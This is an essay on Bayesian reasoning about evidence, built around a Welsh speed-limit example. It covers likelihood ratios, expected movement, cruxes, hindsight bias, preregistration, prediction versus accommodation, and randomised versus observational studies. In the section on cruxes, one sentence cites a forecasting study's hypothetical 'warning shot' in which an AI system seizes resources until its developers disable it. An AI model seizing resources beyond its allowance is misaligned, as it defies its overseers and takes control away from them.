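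Findings are independent in the sense she needs if, once she assumes that the limit helps (or that it doesn't), learning one doesn't change how likely she thinks the others are. Hospital admissions would be a poor third finding because hospitals and police largely count the same injuries. If the police figures show a gap, the hospital figures probably will too, whether or not the limit caused it.

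Turing's team used this arithmetic in 1941. According to Good, Turing called the ratio the factor in favour of a hypothesis, and the codebreakers added up the logarithms of these factors as a score, because adding is easier than multiplying. Their unit was the *ban*, named after Banbury, where a printer made their stationery. One ban is a ratio of 10. Good thought that a tenth of a ban, or *deciban*, was about the smallest amount of evidence a person could notice. A deciban is a ratio of about 5/4, which would take Carys from 30% to 35%. She needs about thirteen decibans to get from 30% to 90%.

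But she can't plan the research to guarantee that she collects thirteen. Drivers might not have slowed down, and then she would have to move her probability the other way. Yudkowsky concludes that people can only look for evidence to test a theory, not to confirm it.

### Conditions that almost never come true

Carys's friend might suggest something more dramatic than a ten-point gap, such as a year in which nobody dies on any 20mph or 30mph road in Wales. Suppose this has a probability of 0.01 if the limit helps and 0.0001 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 100, which makes this sound like a much better condition.

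| | Ten-point gap | Year without a death |
|---|---|---|
| Chance if the limit helps | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Chance if it doesn't | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 100 |
| Carys's chance of seeing it | 0.38 | 0.003 |
| Her credence if it happens | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Her credence if it doesn't | 0.10 | 0.298 |
| Expected movement | 0.25 | 0.004 |

The last row is the *expected movement*, the average distance her credence will move in either direction. For the ten-point gap, her credence has a 38% chance of rising by 0.33 and a 62% chance of falling by 0.20, so the expected movement is 0.25. For the year without a death, it has about a one in 330 chance of rising by 0.68 and will otherwise fall by 0.002. The expected movement is 0.004, about sixty times smaller. She would almost certainly wait a year and end up with nearly the same credence.

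If p is her credence, a the chance of the evidence if the claim is true, and b its chance if the claim is false, her expected movement is 2 × p × (1 − p) × the difference between a and b. How far she should expect to move therefore depends on the difference between a and b, while how far a result moves her when it arrives depends on their ratio. A condition with a huge ratio is still of little use if both chances are tiny. The formula also implies that people who are already nearly certain should expect to move very little, so expecting this isn't necessarily a sign of stubbornness.

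*Value of information* is the general term for how much a piece of evidence is worth before one has seen it. McCaslin and colleagues based their measure of it on the expected update, so an event that would completely change a forecaster's mind still scores low if the forecaster thinks it very unlikely. They also asked interviewees for events with at least a 10% chance of occurring, in some cases supposing that an earlier event had already happened, and the year without a death would not have met that threshold.

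Expected movement is worth wanting, even though the average credence stays the same, because Carys can expect it to bring her closer to the truth. If the limit helps, her credence will rise to 0.52 on average, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 0.20 on average. The probability she can expect to give the right answer, whichever it is, rises from 0.58 before she looks at the evidence to 0.71 after. Fernandez (2019), in *The Principle of Predicted Improvement*, states the general theorem that, on average, evidence never lowers this number.

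Evidence can also be worth money if it changes what someone does. In an example from *Value of Imperfect Information* (Doss-Gollin, 2026), carrying an umbrella costs $5 in inconvenience, being caught in the rain without one costs $50, and the chance of rain is 30%. Without a forecast, taking the umbrella is better, because leaving it at home costs $15 on average. With a perfect forecast, you would take it only on wet days, which would cut the average cost from $5 to $1.50, so the forecast is worth $3.50.

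Now suppose the forecast is only as good as Carys's evidence, and predicts rain before 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. When it predicts rain, you take the umbrella, as you would have done anyway. When it doesn't, the chance of rain drops to 0.10, and leaving the umbrella at home costs $4.84 on average, only 16 cents less than taking it. The forecast is worth only about ten cents a day, even though it changes your credence a lot. A forecast as uninformative as the year without a death would be worth nothing, because you would take the umbrella whatever it predicted.

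In 1967 Good proved the general result that free evidence never makes a decision worse on average, and improves it only if some possible result would change the choice. Someone who looks at the evidence first can still do what they would have done without it, so they can't expect to lose by looking. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, shows that others had reached similar results earlier. Frank Ramsey proved one in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931.

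### What makes a crux worth naming

The idea of a crux comes from the "double crux" method of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. CFAR defines a double crux as a belief that two people disagree about, where either of them would switch sides in the main dispute if they changed their mind about that belief. In CFAR's example, two people disagree about whether pupils should wear uniforms. One thinks uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes, and the other thinks they don't.

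When beliefs are stated as probabilities, a crux doesn't have to settle the matter completely. Suppose both people agree that uniforms are 90% likely to do more good than harm if they reduce this kind of judging, and only 10% likely to if they don't. One is 85% sure that uniforms reduce it, and the other is 20% sure. So the first is 78% confident that uniforms do more good than harm, and the second is 26% confident. Once they find out whether uniforms reduce the judging, they will agree, at either 90% or 10%. Before then, the first should expect to move by about 20 percentage points on average and the second by about 26, so each has a reason to help find out.

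The crux would be much less useful if one of them were already 99% sure of the answer, or if the answer would move them only from 60% to 55%. People often name cruxes like these, choosing either a result they are sure won't happen, so they don't expect to have to change their mind, or one that would barely affect their view. The way to check is to ask for three probabilities: how likely they think the result is, how likely they would think their view is if it happened, and how likely if it didn't.

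Asking for all three can also show that someone hasn't decided which way the evidence would move them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the AI study, the experts thought human extinction more likely if there were first a "warning shot", such as an AI system that seized resources until its developers had to disable it. One reader was surprised, because a warning shot might frighten governments into acting. The experts may well have been right, but to answer the reader they would need to say how common warning shots are in futures that end in extinction and how common in the rest, allowing for what governments would do.

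CFAR wrote that its teaching of double crux was weakest on how to find cruxes, and its handbook labels *Double Crux* "preliminary/tentative". People can use the arithmetic to check whether a crux is worth pursuing, but they have to find the crux some other way.

### Guesses instead of exact numbers

An obvious objection is that people don't have likelihoods in their heads. Carys can't know that the gap has an 80% chance of appearing if the limit helps, rather than 70% or 90%.

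She doesn't need to know the exact ratio. If she can say only that it is somewhere between 2 and 8, the gap would take her to between 46% and 77%. That range is wide, but all of it is well above 30%, and her friend now knows more than Rhys or Owen told him. Often the order of magnitude is enough, since a finding with a ratio of 200 is much stronger evidence than one with a ratio of 2. Good thought that ranges of probability were more fundamental than exact values, and wrote that he had said so in about fifty publications. He used exact values for simplicity.

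He also thought that the ratio is often easier to judge than the two probabilities in it. In a trial, the chance of this exact evidence is tiny whether or not the accused is guilty, but a juror may still have a fair idea of how much better guilt explains it. He suggested splitting the evidence into pieces, judging them separately, and checking that the judgments are consistent. But the ratio alone doesn't show whether a condition is worth waiting for. Chances of 0.04 and 0.01 have the same ratio as 0.8 and 0.2, but they give an expected movement of only 0.013.

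Conservation of expected evidence is another check, and it doesn't require likelihoods. Suppose somebody who is 30% sure says, "I'd go up to 60% if the gap appears and down to 28% if it doesn't, and I think it's fifty-fifty." The average is 44%, not 30%, so one of the numbers has to change. To keep both the 60% and the 28%, they would have to give the gap only about a one in sixteen chance of appearing. Most people would rather accept that their probability should fall further if the gap doesn't appear.

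### Credences of 0 and 1

Someone with a credence of 0 has odds of 0, and 0 multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still 0, so no evidence can change their mind. The same is true of someone with a credence of 1. If Popper were right that every scientific theory has a probability of zero, no eclipse observation could have made Einstein's theory more probable.

Evidence can greatly lower a credence that is close to, but not exactly, 1. A person who is 99% sure should drop only to 96% after a finding that is four times as probable if they are wrong, but to 28% after four independent findings of that strength. Someone who is 100% sure should still be 100% sure after four thousand. People who say "I'm 100% sure" probably mean something like 99%, and it is worth asking them, because if they do, they can say what evidence would change their mind.

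A claim that seems almost impossible raises the opposite difficulty, since it is hard to say whether your credence is one in a thousand or one in a billion. In what Good called the device of imaginary results, you imagine evidence for the claim piling up until you would be undecided, then work backwards to how confident you were at the start. Suppose a woman says that she can read minds, and she tries to name which of five cards someone is looking at. Assuming a telepath would always be right, each right answer is five times as probable if she is telepathic as if she is guessing. If it would take ten right answers in a row to make you undecided, your odds against her at the start were about ten million to one.

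### Explanations nobody had listed

In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook on probability, the physicist E. T. Jaynes discussed a real experiment of this kind, in which Gloria Stewart guessed 37,100 cards and got 9,410 right. Luck would have given her about 7,420, with a typical error of 77 either way. If telepathy and luck were the only possibilities, the likelihood ratio would be so large that the probability of telepathy would have more than a hundred nines after the decimal point.

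Jaynes wasn't convinced, and he didn't think he was being dogmatic. Mrs Stewart might have used a small mirror, or the researchers might have left out her bad days, made mistakes in the records, or invented the whole thing. Any of these would predict the results about as well as telepathy would. Suppose fraud or error of this sort has a prior probability of one in a thousand, and telepathy one in ten billion. The results rule out luck but don't favour telepathy over fraud or error, which stays ten million times as probable. More impressive results of the same kind would only make Jaynes surer that something had gone wrong.

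Boghossian's student, who was sure that the photographs of Obama drinking beer were fakes, seems to be reasoning in the same way. But faking many photographs from unconnected sources is much harder than faking one, so the student's explanation should have become less probable with each new photograph. Unlike the student, Jaynes also explained what would change his mind. The believers in telepathy would have to make deception less probable than telepathy itself.

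This had happened to him too. When he and a student, G. L. Bretthorst, developed a method for analysing signals that was orders of magnitude more precise than the usual one, people didn't believe them at first. A claim of a 50% improvement would have been easier to accept. They then gave away the computer programs so that doubters could try the method on data of their own choosing, and it won acceptance. Educated people in the eighteenth century had likewise dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky, until a fall at Laigle in 1803 left fragments that French scientists could examine.

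Carys's 20% covers every way the gap could appear if the limit does nothing, including the one Rhys worries about, that people are driving less. Suppose she gave a 10% chance to a drop in Welsh traffic, unconnected with the limit, that would produce the gap by itself. If Rhys persuades her that the chance is 50%, the gap becomes more probable whether or not the limit helps, and its likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.6. Seeing the gap would then raise her probability that the limit helps from 30% to only 41%.

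The LessWrong post *good if make prior after data instead of before* suggests a way to handle explanations that nobody listed beforehand. You look at the data to see which ones matter, then ask how probable you would have thought them if you hadn't looked. A commenter replied that this gives up the coherence that makes Bayesian reasoning attractive. The commenter is right about the mathematics, and the practice is also open to abuse, since you can easily convince yourself that you always thought traffic would fall. Still, people will sometimes have to do it, as the chemists did with chlorine.

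They can do it less often by imagining surprising results in advance. Metodiev and colleagues point out that if merely thinking about a possible result gives you a reason to change your credence, the model you started with was faulty or incomplete. Carys could ask how she would explain a gap of sixty points. She would probably suspect that a police force had stopped recording minor injuries, and she could add that possibility to her list before the figures are known.

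## Why the conditions should be named before the evidence comes

Carys could do all of this arithmetic after the police figures come out. Her probabilities would be no harder to write down then, and she would know more about the traffic and the quality of the data. The argument for writing them down beforehand has four premises:

1. People judge evidence partly by whether it suits them.
2. Once people know a result, they misjudge what they would have expected without it.
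3. A condition written down early limits both errors.
4. It also lets other people check whether its author has kept to it.

### Judging a study by its result

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, recruited 48 undergraduates, some in favour of capital punishment and some against it. They showed each student two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters crime, one suggesting that it does and the other that it doesn't. If the studies are equally good, they should cancel out. For example, likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4 multiply to 1, which should leave beliefs unchanged. But students on both sides found the study that agreed with them more convincing, in its methods as well as its results, and they ended up further apart.

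People take evidence at face value when it agrees with them and look hard for faults when it doesn't. Psychologists call this *biased assimilation*.

Some of this is reasonable. Someone with good grounds for thinking that executions don't deter murder should be a little suspicious of a study that finds they do, much as Jaynes was suspicious of Mrs Stewart's card guessing. It is harder to defend judging the method by its result. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) reports a larger experiment based on the same design. One of the invented studies in that experiment compared ten pairs of neighbouring American states, where one state in each pair had the death penalty and the other didn't. In eight pairs the murder rate was higher in the state with the death penalty. A supporter of capital punishment might fairly object that neighbouring states differ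 in other ways, but the objection would be just as fair if the rate had been lower in eight of the ten. Saying whether you trust this kind of comparison before you see the numbers keeps your judgement of the method from depending on the result.

Lord and his colleagues also thought that showing two opposed groups the same evidence could drive them further apart, but later research supports this much less well. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and found plenty of biased assimilation. They also found polarisation when people reported how their own views on capital punishment had changed. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) concluded that mixed evidence only occasionally makes moderate people more extreme.

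Guess and Coppock found no sign that contrary evidence backfires in any of their three experiments, which covered gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment. Nearly 700 people took part in the capital punishment experiment. According to the paper's appendix, each study supporting deterrence raised belief in it by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale among people with moderate views, and each study against it lowered belief by about as much. Even among people with the most extreme views, a study against deterrence lowered belief by about 0.3 points.

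Asking people what would change their minds would be pointless if contrary evidence only made them more stubborn, so this is encouraging. The first premise depends only on the finding that ratings are biased, and that finding has held up.

### What people think they expected

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports experiments on how learning an outcome affects people's judgments. In the design that LessWrong's *Hindsight bias* describes, students read about the background to the British war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, a war whose ending most people don't know. They said how probable they would have thought each of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group heard nothing about the ending. The other four groups each heard that a different outcome had happened, which was false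 for three of them.

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. People who had heard an outcome thought it had been more likely all along, whether or not the report was true. They also changed their minds about which facts in the account were relevant.

Hindsight can weaken evidence without our noticing. Suppose Owen is 20% sure that the speed limit helps. In 2023 he would have agreed with Carys that the ten-point gap had an 80% chance of appearing if the limit helped and a 20% chance if it did nothing, so seeing the gap should move him to 50%. By 2025 he has seen it, and he feels that Welsh casualties were always going to fall. He now thinks the gap had a 60% chance of appearing even if the limit did nothing. The likelihood ratio drops from 4 to 1.3, and he moves only to 25%. He hasn't lied or done his sums wrong, and he probably thinks he is being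 careful. Megan can't make this mistake so easily, because she has already told her friend that she would move to 50%.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues replicated the effect in 2021 with 890 participants. The average effect was 0.60 standard deviations, which means the typical person who knew the outcome would give it a higher probability than about 73% of those who didn't. Pinto found no significant difference in 2024. Seda and colleagues, who preregistered their study, also failed to replicate the effect in 2025 and concluded that the original experiment had "low replicability".

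A non-significant result can mean only that the sample was too small, as with Belfast's yearly collision counts, and the one success was a large study. Still, the second premise has weaker support than the first. Also, Fischhoff's design asked people what they *would have* predicted, which is close to asking what they remember predicting but isn't the same. The case for naming conditions early doesn't depend entirely on that premise. Even if Owen remembers perfectly what he expected in 2023, his friend can't check his memory, and a written condition would settle any argument about it.

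### What happened when researchers had to write it down

No experiment of this kind shows whether it helps neighbours arguing about a speed limit to write down in advance what would change their minds. The closest evidence comes from *preregistration*, which means publishing a study's hypotheses and planned analysis before anyone sees the data.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered beforehand, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main thing the treatment was meant to improve. For the 25 trials published from 2000 onwards, researchers had to enter each trial in a public register first and name its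 primary outcome. Only 2 of these (8%) found a significant benefit on that outcome.

A heart trial can measure many outcomes, such as deaths, strokes, heart attacks, blood pressure and the width of arteries. If a drug does nothing and researchers measure twenty unrelated outcomes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% test for significance. Researchers who can choose their main outcome afterwards will therefore often have a benefit to report. Kaplan and Irvin found that in 12 of the 25 registered trials, some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome showed a significant benefit. If the researchers had been free to pick, nearly half of those trials could have reported a success, which isn't far below the 57% that did before 2000.

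The comparison has the same weakness as comparing Welsh casualties before and after the speed limit, because other things also changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one explanation, that it was harder to show a benefit in later trials because new drugs were being compared with better old ones. The share of trials using a placebo barely changed, from 60% to 64%. But ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the change. Their count of 12 trials out of 25 doesn't have this problem, because it concerns outcomes within the same trials, but it shows only that researchers would have had the opportunity to choose among those outcomes.

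Psychology has a stricter version, the *registered report*, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

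The 96% is too high to believe. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which is a common target, would succeed only 80% of the time. With such a high success rate, a reader also learns very little from one more success. Suppose half the hypotheses in the ordinary papers were true. For 96% of the papers to report success, at least 92% of those with false hypotheses must have reported it, which gives a published success a likelihood ratio of at most 1.09. Now suppose half the hypotheses in the registered reports were also true, and that 80% of the true ones succeeded. Their overall success rate of 44% then implies that only 8% of the false ones did, and the ratio is 10. The true proportions are unknown, but the ratios would differ greatly under most plausible guesses.

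Not all of the difference comes from researchers choosing their hypotheses or analyses late. Journals tend to favour positive results and turn down others, but they can't select registered reports by their results. Scheel and colleagues think that less of this selection, fewer false positives, or both could plausibly explain the difference. Researchers may also save registered reports for ideas they doubt. Selection by journals matters less for the heart trials, since an earlier analysis by the institute found that 97% of its trials of that size were published.

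People arguing about Wales have as much freedom as the heart researchers had. They can use official data to say that casualties on 20mph and 30mph roads fell by 11.0%, 17.4%, 23.8% or 35%, depending on the period, the severity of the injuries and whether the figures are adjusted. Megan gave up that freedom when she chose all injuries, a comparison with England and the end of 2024.

### Whether the date can matter

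A critic could accept all this and still say that dates have nothing to do with evidence. Bayes' rule has no term for the date, so Carys's likelihood ratio for the gap is 4 whether she works it out in 2023 or in 2026.

Philosophers have had a similar argument about scientific theories since the nineteenth century. A theory *predicts* a finding if nobody used the finding to build the theory, and *accommodates* it if somebody did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell thought a theory can't correctly predict something surprising by luck. Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have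 some other reason for believing it, and that this reason is what makes the theory more credible.

Sometimes accommodation is obviously fine. *State of the field*, by Douglas and Magnus, discusses Hitchcock and Sober's example of Marsha, who holds a tape measure against her desk, reads 150, and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. Nobody would trust her more if she had guessed the width first.

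Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, described a case that supports the opposite view. A man watches 99 tosses of a coin, reads back the results, and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Most people give him about a 50% chance of being right. Another man writes down 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 tosses match his list. His list also has heads for the hundredth toss, and most people are now nearly certain that he is right.

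The two men have made the same statement about the same 100 tosses, and the same 99 results support it, but one man made it before the tosses and the other after seeing those 99 results. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that somebody has a reliable way of foreseeing tosses. A person who is only guessing has about a one in 600 billion billion billion chance of getting 99 right, so after 99 correct predictions a reliable method is far more probable than luck. Anyone can read back 99 results they have already seen, so doing that has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that the person can foresee tosses.

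Maher proved that prediction counts for more under certain conditions, and noted that it may not without them. One condition is that we are unsure how reliable the method is. If we already knew that the man was guessing, his 99 correct predictions would be a fluke, and his next guess would still have a 50-50 chance of being right.

Marc Lange, another philosopher, changed the example so that the 99 results alternate between tails and heads. Now both men predict that the hundredth toss will continue the pattern, and we believe them about equally because we can see the pattern ourselves.

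Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, reach a similar view by considering *overfitting*, which means fitting a theory to the accidents in the data as well as the real pattern. They imagine Penny, who builds a theory from some of the data and correctly predicts the rest, and Annie, who builds hers after seeing all of it. If both arrive at the same theory, there is no reason to trust Penny's more. But if we can't see the theories or how they were built, Penny's success is a sign that she hasn't overfitted, and we have no such sign for Annie.

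So the critic is right that the date doesn't change the likelihood ratio, but Carys's friend has only her estimate of it. If she gives the estimate after the figures are out, he can't tell whether she would have said 4 if the gap had gone the other way. Given Fischhoff's results, she may not be able to tell either. The date would matter less if she showed her working. If she got her 20% by counting how often two neighbouring countries had drifted ten points apart in past published figures, anybody could repeat the count, and it would hardly matter when she did it.

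Douglas and Magnus open with a scientist who secretly collects some data, adjusts her theory to fit, and then publicly predicts what she has already found. Most people feel she has cheated, even though the theory and the data would be the same if she had been open about it. Owen would be doing much the same if he looked up the casualty figures, told his friend that a twenty-point gap would convince him, and let the friend discover that the gap was only eighteen or nineteen. He would be pretending to have an open mind when he had already decided.

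Stating a condition publicly in advance has a drawback, which is that it gives people a reason to tamper with the evidence. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that data which existed before a theory are less likely to be faked in its favour, because nobody could have known what to fake, though he thinks prediction can still have advantages of its own. Similarly, a minister who has promised to drop a policy unless injuries fall by a tenth has a reason to put pressure on whoever counts the injuries. Megan has no influence over the police, so her condition avoids this problem, but politicians and drug companies should leave the counting to somebody with no stake in the result.

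### Evidence nobody thought of

People can only set conditions for evidence they have imagined, and some of the most important evidence is unexpected. After the 1919 eclipse, the astronomers had three sets of results, one of which seemed to contradict Einstein. They discarded it because they decided the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. If they had been bound by a rule written before they sailed that didn't mention mirrors, they might have had to count that result against him.

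The philosopher Deborah Mayo defends what the astronomers did. She calls a test of a claim *severe* if the claim would probably fail the test if it were false, and she thinks the claim about the mirror had passed such a test. But Robert Hudson thinks there was good reason to doubt that the result was unreliable. Either way, the astronomers needed to be able to respond to something they hadn't foreseen.

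Stating a condition doesn't prevent someone from responding to evidence they didn't foresee. Megan's promise to move to 50% if she saw the gap didn't commit her to ignoring everything else. If a study in 2025 finds that drivers on Welsh 20mph roads have started looking at their phones more, she should take it into account. She should also tell her friend that she hadn't thought of it before, so that he can be a little more sceptical of the weight she gives it.

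The extra scepticism is fair, because there are many possible surprises and people notice the ones that suit them. Mayo discusses a study that compared a long list of experiences in infancy, such as nursing, weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting and how well the child settled at school. The researchers found several strong correlations, but they had compared so many pairs that some would probably have appeared by chance even if nothing in infancy made any difference. One such correlation would be a good reason to run another study before changing how anyone weans a baby.

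A surprising finding can also suggest a condition to name before the next evidence comes. The chemist Dmitri Mendeleev noticed that the properties of the known elements recurred at intervals when he arranged them by atomic weight. He found this pattern in data that chemists already had, and many of them were sceptical. In 1871, he said that three undiscovered elements belonged in gaps in the pattern and described what each would be like. Chemists found the first, now called gallium, within a few years, and then scandium. The Royal Society gave him a medal in 1882, four years before anyone found the third, germanium.

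Maher points out that two more elements on top of 62 would be very little extra evidence if all evidence counted alike, yet chemists became much more confident. He concludes that they were impressed because Mendeleev had described the new elements in advance. Historians still disagree about this, and Douglas and Magnus think it remains unclear whether the predictions persuaded chemists more than the neat arrangement of the known elements did. Even so, once the descriptions were in print, anyone could compare them with the elements found later.

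The heart researchers could do the same with the 12 trials that showed an unplanned benefit. Registration doesn't stop them from reporting the benefit. Readers can see that it wasn't the outcome the researchers had named, and the researchers can name it as the primary outcome of their next trial.

### Conditions chosen because they are safe

Some people will name a precise condition early but deliberately choose one that will never be met. Rhys could say he would change his mind after a year without a death on any 20mph or 30mph road, but that is so unlikely that he can expect his view to hardly move.

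If Rhys names his condition early, his friend can ask for his probabilities while there is still time to choose another condition. If Rhys thinks there is only a one in 330 chance of such a year, the friend can say, "That won't happen. What might happen that would change your mind?" The conversation is no use once the figures are out. If Rhys had waited until then, he could have kept his view without naming a condition.

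Rhys might also exaggerate the chance, and say that a year without a death is quite likely. One unmet condition won't expose him, because even fairly likely things often fail to happen, but a record of several would. Suppose that over the years he names ten unrelated conditions that would change his mind on various subjects, and gives each a 30% chance of being met. If he is right about the chances, the probability that none will be met is less than 3%. If none is, his friend should suspect that Rhys picks conditions he expects to fail, or badly overestimates how likely he is to be proved wrong.

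Naming a safe condition, one that is unlikely to be met, isn't always a dodge. People who are nearly certain for good reasons may honestly be unable to think of a likely event that would change their minds much. They can still name events that would shift their views a little, and say how likely those are. Psychologists can test whether people's views really shift as much as they predicted by asking them in advance and then showing them the evidence.

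## How this differs from demanding randomised trials

Owen said that only a randomised trial would change his mind about the speed limit. Even if he also said which result he wanted and how much it would change his view, he would still be claiming that no other evidence counts, which Megan never did. People can name findings that would change their minds without ruling out other kinds of evidence. Whether Owen is justified in ruling them out depends on what randomisation does and how much worse the alternatives are.

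### What drawing lots achieves

When researchers compare places that got a treatment with places that didn't, the gap they observe has two parts:

observed gap = effect of the treatment + gap there would have been anyway

Suppose half of a hundred towns have councils that are keen on road safety, and injuries in those towns would fall further than elsewhere with or without the limit. If somebody picks fifty towns at random to get the limit, between 20 and 30 of them will be keen about 97% of the time. Averaged over all possible draws, injuries in the two groups would have fallen equally without the limit. Any single draw can still leave a difference by chance, but statisticians can measure that uncertainty, and it shrinks as trials get bigger. Confounding doesn't shrink, because even among ten thousand towns the keen ones would be more likely to choose the limit.

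Drawing lots needs no technology, but the idea of using it in medical trials took a long time to catch on. *In Praise of Observational Evidence*, by the public health researcher Lennart Finke, traces the history. In 1648 the Flemish doctor Jan Baptist van Helmont proposed dividing 200 or 500 poor people with fevers by lot, treating half of them without bloodletting, and counting the funerals, with 300 florins at stake. The Danish doctor Johannes Fibiger came close to randomising in 1898, when he assigned 484 diphtheria patients to treatment by the day they arrived at the hospital. Britain's Medical Research Council began planning its trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis in 1946, which many people count as the first modern randomised trial.

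### Questions a trial leaves open

A trial measures an effect in the people who take part. Finke wanted to know whether having a skilled health worker at a birth makes Ethiopian mothers more likely to vaccinate their babies. The closest large trial, which the World Health Organization began in 1996, compared levels of care in pregnancy across 53 clinics in Argentina, Cuba, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. It included about 24,000 women, none of them in Ethiopia, and every group received some care.

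Trials are also bad at finding rare harms. Suppose a vaccine seriously injures one person in 50,000, and researchers give it to 15,000 people and a placebo to another 15,000. On average they would see 0.3 injuries from the vaccine, so about three times in four they would see none. *RFK Jr.'s Next Move* (2026), by the vaccine researcher Paul Offit, lists several confirmed rare harms, such as an intestinal blockage caused by a rotavirus vaccine and narcolepsy caused by a European swine flu vaccine. Doctors mostly found such harms by following large numbers of people after the vaccines were in use.

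Some effects take decades to appear. Lung cancer usually develops twenty or thirty years after someone starts smoking, and few people would keep to an assigned habit for that long. Some treatments would also be unethical to assign. To test his question directly, Finke would have had to tell half of a group of women in labour that the doctor was leaving.

Owen could reply that this shows only that trials are difficult. He would be right that an observational study doesn't get better just because a trial is impossible. So the question is how much weaker the study is than a trial would be.

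### One trial against five studies

Suppose a good trial has an 80% chance of a positive result if the speed limit works and a 5% chance if it doesn't. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 16, and would move Carys from 30% to 87% sure that the limit helps.

An observational study might have a 90% chance of a positive result if the limit works, because such studies are often large. If the limit does nothing, there is a 50% chance that the study has a bias that produces a positive result just as often. Without that bias, it has the usual 5% chance of a positive result by fluke. The total chance of a positive result if the limit does nothing is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.475, or about 1.9, so one such study would raise Carys's confidence that the limit works only to 45%.

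Five such studies might each have a different possible bias, unconnected with the others. For example, one might compare Wales with England, another might compare neighbouring streets, and another might follow the same drivers over time. If all five come out positive, their ratios multiply to 24, which is more than the trial's 16.

If all five would share the same bias, because each compares keen councils with the rest, the combined ratio for *n* positive studies is:

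1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × (0.05 ÷ 0.9)ⁿ)

This is 1.9 for one study and 1.99 for two, and it stays below 2 however many are added. A second study makes a fluke very unlikely, but Carys can't use more studies of the same kind to work out whether she is looking at the effect or the bias.

| Evidence, all positive | Likelihood ratio | Carys moves from 30% to |
|---|---|---|
| One trial | 16 | 87% |
| One observational study | 1.9 | 45% |
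| Five studies, separate biases | 24 | 91% |
| Five studies, one shared bias | just under 2 | 46% |

These figures assume that Carys has seen every study done. If journals rejected the negative ones, five positive studies would be weaker evidence.

Owen's position makes sense if everything except a trial has a ratio close to 1, which requires him to think that bias is nearly certain. If he gives bias a 95% chance instead of a half, an observational study has a ratio of 1.05, and it would take 58 independent ones to match the trial. If he gives it a 5% chance, the ratio is nearly 10, and two independent studies are much stronger evidence than the trial. So his friend should ask him how likely he thinks bias is, and why.

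Researchers have tested how closely other methods reproduce the results of randomised trials. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde took a job-training programme that had been tested in a randomised experiment, replaced the control group with people from ordinary surveys, and applied the standard statistical corrections. The answers often differed greatly from the experimental one. In 2023 a group led by Shirley Wang at Harvard reported its attempts to reproduce 32 drug trials from insurance records. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.82, and 0.93 for the half in which the records allowed a close imitation of the trial. Owen would have had better grounds for his rule in labour economics in 1986 than he has for some drug questions now.

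Researchers can also check a particular study for bias. Finke describes one such check, the *negative control*, which repeats the analysis on an outcome the treatment can't affect. If a cancer drug also seems to protect people from being hit by a truck, something is wrong with the comparison. Suppose this check would expose any bias in Carys's study four times out of five. If the study passes, the chance of bias falls from a half to one in six, and the study's ratio rises from 1.9 to 4.7. Two such studies with separate biases would outweigh the trial.

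Owen's rule also applies regardless of the direction of the result. In the example, the bias produces only false positives, so a negative observational study has a ratio of 0.1 divided by 0.525, or 0.19. That is slightly stronger evidence against the limit than a negative trial, which has a ratio of 0.21. To dismiss the observational study, Owen would need to name a different bias that hides real effects.

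### Smoking, hormones and parachutes

Nobody ever randomly assigned people to smoke for thirty years. Austin Bradford Hill, the statistician who had designed the streptomycin trial, did the most to explain why that didn't matter. With the epidemiologist Richard Doll, he had found that cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at many times the rate of non-smokers. In a 1965 lecture he set out nine things to consider before deciding that an association is causal: its strength, its consistency across studies, its specificity, whether the cause comes first, whether more exposure brings more disease, whether it is biologically plausible, whether it fits what else is known, any experimental evidence, and analogy with similar cases. People often call these Hill's criteria, though he said that none was indispensable and none could prove causation.

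Several of them are ways to check for bias. On consistency, Hill noted that 29 studies looking back at patients' habits and seven following smokers forward had all found the link. He inferred that the studies did not all share the same error, which is the assumption behind the third row of the table. But R. A. Fisher, the statistician who had done most to develop randomisation, suggested that every study could share a bias, because some people might have genes that make them more likely both to smoke and to get cancer.

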